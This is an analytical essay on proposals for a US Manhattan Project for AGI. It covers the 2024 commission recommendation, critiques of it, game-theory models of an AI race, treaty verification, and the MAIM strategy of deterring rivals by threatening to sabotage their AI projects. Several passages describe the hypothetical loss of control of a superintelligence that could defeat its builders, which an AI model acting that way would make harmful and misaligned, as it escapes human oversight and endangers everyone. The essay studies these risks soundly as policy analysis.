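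The defense secretary can already grant DX ratings, so an administration could carry out this part of the recommendation without waiting for Congress. The main legal question would be whether building AGI counts as national defense under the Defense Production Act. Priority orders can force a company to sell its products, but they don't change who owns it. In 2026 the government threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic.

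### What the commission left out

Contracts and priority orders are the two mildest of the designs called a "Manhattan Project". Neither would merge the laboratories or put the government in charge of them. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong, Reuters) reported at the time that the commission stressed public-private partnerships. But the commissioners described the two actions as "among" those they recommended, so their wording is also compatible with a more forceful programme.

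The commission gave no budget. Levin and Maas had estimated that a sprint on the scale of the wartime Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy, and Congress would have needed at least a rough figure like that to know what it was being asked to do. The commission also did not choose an agency to run the project. It mentioned the defense secretary only as the official who would assign ratings, and the contracts would come from "the executive branch", which could mean the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or a new agency.

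The commissioners also didn't settle who would own the AGI. A company that built it with public money might keep the model weights and sell the government access, or it might have to hand the weights over. The recommendation's word "acquiring" fits either arrangement. It is therefore unclear who would decide whether to release the system, or who could refuse to let the armed forces use it.

The commission recommended no safety tests for the programme and set no conditions under which it should slow down or stop. In the same report, it asked Congress to have auditors check whether safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China were reliable. It could have addressed the testing of AGI too.

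The project also has no clear end point. The first half of the commission's definition of AGI only requires a system to match people at everything, but the second half requires it to beat the best human at every task. If both halves apply, the commission was asking for something close to superintelligence, which could take years longer than AGI in the usual sense and would be much harder to control. The commission didn't say what the United States should do once it had won, or what would happen if China reached the same goal six months later.

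Congressional committees write the details of a law, so an advisory report can fairly leave the budget to them. I find the omission of safety and ownership harder to excuse, because a member of Congress could support a programme with strict testing and a public owner but oppose one with neither.

### The case for the programme

Jacob Helberg argued for the recommendation more publicly than any other commissioner. At the time, he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. He told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. "China is racing towards AGI", he said, and the United States had to take that extremely seriously. He expected AGI to transform military power. He also described the supply of energy for training large models as an obstacle, and suggested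 that the government could help by making it easier to get permits for data centres.

The historical claim is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on what China is doing. If AGI would give its first owner a large military advantage, the United States has a reason to want it first even if no rival is close. Helberg's claim about China adds urgency by turning a long-term research goal into a race, which makes people willing to accept emergency powers and skip steps.

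The following February, Schriver and Kuiken argued for the recommendation in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Axios noted that both parties were eager to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the new administration planned to regulate AI much. The political climate therefore favoured an AI programme but not safety conditions on it.

### Lovely's critique

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes about the race to build superintelligence, published a critique the day the report came out. He had looked through its 793 pages for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found nothing to support what Helberg had told Reuters. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend an American race. Helberg had not answered Lovely's request for comment.

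The commissioners' summary of China's conduct supports Lovely's point. In the introduction to the report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed AI alongside chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries in which Beijing wants to be self-sufficient and dominant, but did not mention AGI. Judging by their titles, only one of the six hearings that year was about emerging technologies in general. The commission called the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. A close contest across many technologies is a good reason for the United States to worry, but it doesn't show that China had decided to build AGI.

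Lovely pointed to a plan that China's government published in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry. Market forecasts for China in 2030 were already not far below that figure, so he took the plan as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition. He objected that the commission had asked for a wartime effort without showing any evidence of the danger, though he didn't claim that China was definitely not racing. He compared the commission's case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

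Lovely also found technical mistakes in the report. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, a "closed model". It also said that generative AI models "transmit algorithms" into text and images, which doesn't mean anything. He saw the two halves of the AGI definition as part of the same carelessness.

Hyperdimensional and MeriTalk both quote the commission's definition as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the executive summary uses "surpass". Two publications are unlikely to have made the same odd slip independently, so the commission probably released a version with "usurp" and later corrected it.

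### How much the errors matter

One reader agreed with Lovely that the recommendation was dangerous but thought his critique was badly flawed. The reader argued that someone who gets product names wrong can still understand that AGI would be an enormous event, and that picking at mistakes encourages people to try to win arguments when they need a serious discussion. The reader also thought that a 2017 plan was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, since almost everyone had changed their minds about AI in between.

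Lovely replied that these were basic factual errors, and that a commission whose top recommendation was an arms race should have had its draft read by someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 didn't exist. He also argued that if this commission couldn't find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

The report's errors, such as its mistake about ChatGPT, have no bearing on the strategic questions of whether AGI is near, whether the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, or whether government money would bring it sooner. But the commissioners barely argued for their answers to these questions, so a reader who accepted the conclusion they gave Congress had to rely largely on their judgement. The errors are a good reason to trust that judgement less, particularly on AI.

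Lovely's inference about China seems too strong to me. The commission heard 59 witnesses in 2024 and received classified briefings, so it was well placed to find signs of a Chinese AGI programme. But it was also studying many other subjects, from Hong Kong's laws to China's oil purchases, and may not have looked hard for such a programme. Any secret evidence might have gone into the classified annex that the commission can send to Congress with its public report. That possibility gives the public little reason to believe the commission, though, because outsiders can't check such evidence, and politicians who warned of the missile gap could have made the same excuse.

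The same reader pointed out that most people who followed the subject thought China had not been racing up to then, and that it might start because an official American body had called for a race. If it did, later evidence of a Chinese programme wouldn't show that Helberg had been right in 2024.

### What Congress did, and the report of 2025

The commission's recommendations sometimes become policy. Its second key recommendation of 2024 was to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800. Trump suspended that exemption in 2025, first for Chinese goods and then for everyone else's, though he may well have done so without the commission's advice.

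Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The committee's duties include tracking progress towards AGI and working out how the armed forces should adopt such systems and manage the risks. It is sensible to study these questions before deciding on a crash programme, and doing so does not commit the government to one.

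By then the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had published its next report. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and none of the public ones calls for an AGI programme. The top public recommendation was now to create an agency to enforce sanctions and export controls, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. One recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so the commission could have repeated its request for an AGI programme in secret.

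The commissioners still made several recommendations about AI. They wanted Chinese customers to rent the most powerful chips the government allowed them to use, with the chips kept in data centres, rather than own them. They also wanted tracking technology on export-controlled chips and a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. These measures would slow China down or help American industry use AI, without a central project to build a particular system.

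The item in the 2025 list that most resembles the AGI programme concerns quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't manage. The commission proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led its coverage with it. The proposal is far more specific than the AGI one. It sets a date, names the fields in which the United States should be ahead (code-breaking and encryption, drug discovery, and materials science), and describes a new software institute and its work, but its budget is still no more specific than "significant funding".

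The commissioners were also more open about their evidence on quantum computing. They wrote that they were *presuming* China was racing to build a quantum computer that could break codes, and that it was probably hiding its best work. Helberg, by contrast, had stated his claim about AGI as fact.

Another of the 2025 recommendations shows how specific the commission can be when it wants the government to build something. It asked for a government-owned factory to make drones and other unmanned vehicles, run by a contractor chosen by competition and focused on designs that could be in service within 12 to 24 months. Congress could turn that into law without having to guess who would own the factory.

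### The report of 2026

Schriver and Kuiken, who had defended the AGI recommendation in Axios, were chair and vice chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission when they presented its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026. The report included a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from the silicon wafer to the model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarized the report's 30 recommendations and mentioned no AGI programme. The summary was short and may have omitted some details, but it would probably have included a renewed call for a Manhattan Project.

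The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia reported were about Chinese models and American chips. The commission wanted independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before Americans used them in areas such as critical infrastructure. Permission to use them would expire after a set time. It also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. This would put American buyers as a group ahead of Chinese ones. The DX rating of 2024 was also meant to stop other buyers from taking scarce chips, but it would have put one project ahead of everybody, including other American buyers.

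The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had also changed its view of the competition. Its paper *Two Loops*, published in March 2026, described how China's open models and its factories strengthen each other. Cheap models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, and their use there produces practical data. According to the paper, this could give China an advantage even if American models stayed ahead on technical tests. If that is right, a country could build the most capable model first and still lose much of the economic benefit to a rival that used weaker models more widely.

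Two House committee chairmen had similar worries in November 2026. Their report (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, largely because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The chairmen compared this to the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it, because it was affordable and it worked. The chairmen's first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative", by which they meant an American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. A Manhattan Project would be poorly suited to producing one, since the weights would be its most valuable secret.

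## The argument of January 2025 that a race to superintelligence defeats its own aim

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race because he thought superintelligence would let its owner dominate every rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted that premise for the sake of argument but concluded that the United States should not race. Corin Katzke, of the AI research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, finished the paper a month after the congressional commission proposed its AGI programme and posted it online in January 2025.

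### The argument in six steps

1. A state has a reason to race only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the owner could impose its will on every rival. Governments must also understand this and put their own survival first.
2. Such a lead has to arrive suddenly, and it has to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or step in before the end.
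3. A rival that understands the stakes will see the project as a threat to its existence, and may prefer a limited war to losing.
4. Loss of control becomes both more harmful and more likely. A system that can defeat every army can defeat its builder's army too, and a sudden leap leaves little time to work out how to control it.
5. If the builders do keep control, the few people who command the system have the same advantage over their own country that the country has over its rivals. Democracy may not survive that.
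6. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should build it only if it expects others to. States can escape the race if they can check on each other.

Katzke and Futerman address people who already believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and argue that this belief is also the best reason not to race. They don't claim that the belief is true, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

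The claim about war starts from nuclear deterrence, which works because an attacker expects terrible retaliation. A country about to lose that protection might strike American data centres or chip factories first and hope the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid the danger. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has nobody to beat. The project might stay secret, but its demand for power, chips and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race so close that neither side can slow down for safety without falling behind. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

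Pursuing a decisive advantage could lead to loss of control, though the link is less obvious. To provide that advantage, a superintelligence would have to beat every other AI system and every army, so it would probably have to pull far ahead before anyone could react. At that speed, methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on the next, leaving almost no time to find replacements. Katzke and Futerman think that if a leader instead pulled away slowly over many years, rivals would see defeat coming and intervene, or pick up the technology as it spread.

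Aschenbrenner worried that an AI company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. "The Manhattan Trap" raises the same concern for democracy about whoever runs the government's project.

A country would have to avoid war, then loss of control, then the concentration of power to gain anything worthwhile. A project with an 80 percent chance of avoiding each would have only about a 50 percent chance of avoiding all three.

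### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, give each of these outcomes a score.

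Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, express this view in numbers in order to argue against it. The table adds the names of the two countries and gives the American score first in each cell and the Chinese score second. Only the ranking of the scores matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

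If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't change this, because even an American president who was certain that China would hold back would get a higher payoff by racing.

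Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a rabbit alone. Each wants to hunt the stag, but only if the other will too.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The scores are Katzke and Futerman's, with one correction. Read in the usual order, their printed table gives 2 points to a state that holds back while the other races, which would make holding back always the better choice. They say the opposite in the text, so the table above swaps those scores.

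If China holds back, the United States now gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The situation is stable if both countries hold back or if both race, because neither would gain by changing course alone.

The United States can't be sure what China will do, so suppose it puts the chance that China holds back at *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. On these scores, holding back can be the better choice even if a state thinks its rival will probably race.

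That result depends heavily on scores that Katzke and Futerman invented as an illustration. They say that the necessary confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive than mutual racing, but it also depends on the reward for racing against a restrained rival. Increasing that reward from 2 to 9, with the other scores unchanged, raises the necessary confidence from 11 percent to 50 percent.

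In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. On these assumptions, it should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China won't build. Adding the dangers of war and of tyranny at home would lower that threshold. If racing carried a 30 percent risk of disaster in total, 70 percent confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work, but that is true for only some of these numbers.

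### What turns one game into the other

The two games differ in how the danger of racing compares with the prize. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from a single model. Two countries each choose between careful and hurried development of AGI, and exactly one gets there first. If either hurries, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as war, misuse and loss of control.

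Suppose coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20, and a country that hurries alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Hurrying alone then gains it 24 points on average, because its chance of getting the extra 80 points rises by 30 percentage points. If the shared harm is below 24 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

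| Shared cost | Both careful | One hurries (hurried, careful) | Both hurry | Confidence needed before care pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 74, 26 | 50 each | No amount is enough |
| 40 | 60 each | 44, −4 | 20 each | 60 percent |
| 240 | 60 each | −156, −204 | −180 each | 10 percent |

In their notation, *A* is the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the careful country's chance of beating a hurried one, and *c* the shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Dividing that product by *c* gives the confidence in the last column.

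Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared cost is the same whether one country hurries or both do, and that the two governments agree about all the numbers. They warn that changing either assumption could change the game. The restraint they model is milder than Katzke and Futerman's, since somebody builds AGI in every cell of the table. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

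*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the AI and how bad that would be. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to make the race a trust dilemma. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough. The post concludes that an agreement should be possible in principle, because several heads of AI companies accept risks of that size.

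But an agreement that is possible may still require an unrealistic amount of trust. In the nine-times case, a state facing a 10 percent chance of disaster would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint became the better choice. At 20 percent it would need to be about 44 percent sure, and at 30 percent only 26 percent. These figures assume, as the post does, that defeat is as bad as victory is good. If defeat were three times as bad, the state facing a 20 percent chance of disaster would need to be about 62 percent sure. The post is right that fear of losing can't by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear makes the trust dilemma harder to solve.

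Real rivals aren't equal either. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a laggard that can each pause or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. They find four possible situations: both pause because racing looks suicidal, both race, both face a trust dilemma, or only the leader pauses. In the last, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An American president who was ahead and wanted to stop could be in that situation, where reassuring China about American intentions would not stop it from racing.

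Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the countries are nearly level. A smaller prize, or more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, makes a pause easier. They favour the idea of a moratorium, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. They admit that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as governments take loss of control more seriously.

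### What a treaty would cover and how states would check it

Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty that would only ban building superintelligence. Military drones, cyberattack tools and systems that could design biological weapons would need separate agreements.

Katzke and Futerman keep the treaty narrow because of a problem the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a state that shows them too much exposes its military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that the problem is smallest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and no country's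 economy would yet depend on its product.

Satellites and other remote surveillance could spot the construction of such data centres. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into the chips would add more checks. States could also keep their military AI in separate buildings, so that an inspector at a training site wouldn't learn how their weapons worked.

Katzke and Futerman don't think the treaty would need much enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for an international ban on advanced AI, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated such a ban. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rational government that trusted the others even moderately would have no reason to build superintelligence, and that the danger of war would probably deter the rest.

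The claim that inspectors could recognize a superintelligence project is the weakest part of the plan. The companies that own the largest data centres use them both to train models and to serve customers, and several openly say they want to build superintelligence. A satellite can show the size of a building and perhaps how much power it uses, but not what the chips are computing. The treaty would have to limit the size of training runs and let inspectors check them from inside, which brings back the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that detection would also get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less compute.

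### The Triple Risk paper of October 2026

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three risks in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: that a rival overtakes the United States, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of superintelligence. Their list is close to Katzke and Futerman's, but it has defeat by a rival in place of the danger to US democracy, which they mention only briefly.

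Rendall and colleagues are less convinced that a rival would attack to stop an American project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over computing that looks harmless. They still think a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

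They also describe how a race could start a war by accident. Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let a machine decide when to launch its missiles. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count warheads, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. These risks arise if governments fear that superintelligence might be decisive, whether or not it would be, so the warning applies even to people who reject Katzke and Futerman's starting point.

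The two papers disagree most about the remedy. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on development would last, because better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more faith in safety research, done jointly with China if possible and alone if not. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its safety methods with the other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

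Sharing safety research is easier than agreeing on a treaty and doesn't depend on trust, but it only addresses the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Even if China received every American safety method, it would still fear a superintelligence that the United States controlled, and the shared methods might help it build its own faster.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that the US government doesn't always act as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to Chinese buyers under certain conditions. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the moratorium paper with Roussel, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

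### Replies to the argument

A government can want better AI than China's without wanting to dominate the world. This is an objection to step 1, the claim that only a decisive advantage gives a state a reason to race, and Katzke and Futerman largely accept it. They say that keeping a general technological lead is a different policy that doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Their argument therefore doesn't cover funding research, controlling chip exports or spreading AI through the economy. It might not cover part of the commission's programme either, if the commission used "AGI" to mean a system that merely matches people. The argument still applies, but mainly to plans like Aschenbrenner's.

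The Chinese government may not see a clear distinction between keeping a general lead in AI and racing to superintelligence, because an American company would do both by training ever stronger models. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest an alternative to both racing and slowing down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reached AGI first.

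A more serious objection to step 1 is that superintelligence might bring a large military advantage that isn't decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, and the technology needn't arrive in one sudden leap. People could then want the advantage without having to believe in the catastrophe.

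Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that without a decisive advantage the race has no end point, and a country that comes second can catch up. The RAND model partly supports them. If the extra value of coming first falls from 80 points to 40 and the shared cost stays at 40, the confidence needed drops from 60 percent to 30. But if the shared cost also halves, to 20, the confidence needed returns to 60 percent. So the claim that a race must defeat itself fails against this reply, though opponents of racing might still win an ordinary argument about costs and benefits.

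Supporters of a race can also dispute step 4 by arguing that loss of control is unlikely. Roussel and colleagues note that the median expert forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, though in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave disasters on that scale at least a 10 percent chance. In the LessWrong post's model, a 5 percent risk puts the countries in a trust dilemma only if the disaster is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would say extinction is easily that bad, but a commenter on the post pointed out that a leader might also value winning very highly, because superintelligence could keep them from dying of old age. Supporters add that safety researchers need powerful AI to study and to help with their work, so a delay might gain them little.

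Katzke and Futerman's argument still holds if the risk of losing control is low, because the dangers of war and concentrated power don't depend on the AI disobeying anyone. A perfectly obedient superintelligence might make both worse. But the argument then depends on rivals being willing to fight, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

The objection hardest to answer is that China might cheat, which would undermine step 6, the move from shared danger to mutual restraint. Aschenbrenner thought breaking a treaty would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash, in a social media post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that a country that keeps a ban can't retaliate against one that breaks it. A nuclear power can fire back after an attack, but nobody can build a superintelligence after the other side has switched one on.

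Katzke and Futerman's premises make this worse, because if the advantage arrives in a sudden leap, a country that cheats has to avoid detection only during the final stage. Abraham and colleagues' model has a similar difficulty when the countries choose repeatedly. Each can punish the other for hurrying by hurrying in every later round, but the punishment comes too late if AGI has already arrived. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain while the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is low. That favours signing a treaty early, when most governments feel little need for one.

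In a trust dilemma, neither side has a reason to cheat if both see the danger in the same way. But if Chinese leaders thought the risk of losing control was tiny, they could face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and would gain by cheating even if the United States kept its word. Washington would therefore have to find out how Beijing judges that risk, as well as what it is building.

Katzke and Futerman's case for verified restraint holds up against this reply only where verification is good enough. It gives the United States no reason to stop alone, because in a trust dilemma a state that expects its rival to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be right against an opponent that is certain to race, but they don't think China is certain to, and they point out that US actions will affect China's decision.

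## How China might respond: sabotage, theft or a programme of its own

Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival might attack an American superintelligence project before it succeeded. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on that danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization. Schmidt had chaired the national commission of 2021, and Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, at the time.

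In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They say its supporters assume that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of everyone dying if the United States lost control of the AI, rather than act to stop the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to act. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.

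The strategy has two other parts, according to Michael Mazarr, a RAND specialist on deterrence: keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, and staying competitive with China (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). It does not call for the United States to give up on AI.

### The steps from spying to strikes

If the US government moved the leading laboratories onto a few guarded sites, Chinese intelligence would notice the construction, the chip orders, the new power supply and that well-known researchers had stopped publishing. Spies would then try to find out whether AI systems were doing AI research and development without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They consider it the most likely route to dominance, because a country only a few months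 ahead could use it to pull far ahead before anyone caught up.

China would have reason to fear the project whether the Americans kept control of a superintelligence or lost it. An American promise to use the system peacefully wouldn't reassure China much, since few governments would trust a rival's promise when their survival was at risk.

A threatened state could respond in steps, each more open and more violent than the one before:

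1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. It secretly interferes with the project's computing, so that the training of a model slows down or fails.
3. It openly attacks the project's computer systems.
4. It strikes data centres or the supply of chips with conventional weapons.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the other side a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. States have used some of these steps against nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, American cyber sabotage in North Korea, and Allied sabotage of Germany's atomic work in the Second World War.

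The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. But under MAIM a state attacks before its rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr thinks this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

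Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest several ways to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and agree on inspections. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival took it as a sign of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would prevent a war for some years, until states could set up something more reliable.

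The last suggestion conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan for isolated, guarded data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions, and that its rivals could then justifiably consider stronger measures. A merged secret laboratory would therefore look especially threatening, even if its managers only wanted to keep thieves out.

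### Whether the threat would work

A government could misread what it saw. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and prepare to sabotage it. A government could also miss an advance that came from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed much less computing infrastructure than American developers to build its R1 model, released in January 2025, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

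Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals include inspections to improve visibility. That is fair, but MAIM makes attacks depend on intelligence about a rival, so that intelligence has to be good. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also points out that the strategy is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

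Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the red line at large numbers of AI systems designing the next generation on their own. That line could be blurred, judging by Anthropic's ratings of how much of its AI research its own model "leads". If that share kept rising, a Chinese official would have to decide whether the danger began at 50 percent, at 90 percent or when human supervision stopped, and would have no published figures to go on if the project were secret.

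Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a precise line is essential. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. The comparison only partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view, because a state can easily choose not to attack a power grid, while a company that improves its models every month may not know which improvement will provoke an attack.

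Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave a rival too little time to notice it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval between recursion and superintelligence at months to years.

They are confident that states could do serious damage in that time. The best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and money that a project could otherwise spend on research.

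MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers watch training closely and can go back to the last version that worked. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney say a project could also move its training elsewhere, rebuild after a strike, or spread its computing across many sites. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He admits this is a small sample.

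Sabotage is a weaker deterrent if it might fail. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and their RAND colleagues argue that a state which gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it. If sabotage has a 70 percent chance of stopping the project, a state that carries on still has a 30 percent chance of getting superintelligence, so it may as well try unless it fears war or minds wasting the money. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because it would make the project more expensive and push its managers towards less dangerous methods.

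Fear of war may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by protecting its data centres and promising massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better protection carries a further danger. If data centres become very resistant to secret sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles would still threaten them, and a crisis could move straight to missile strikes, the most violent option.

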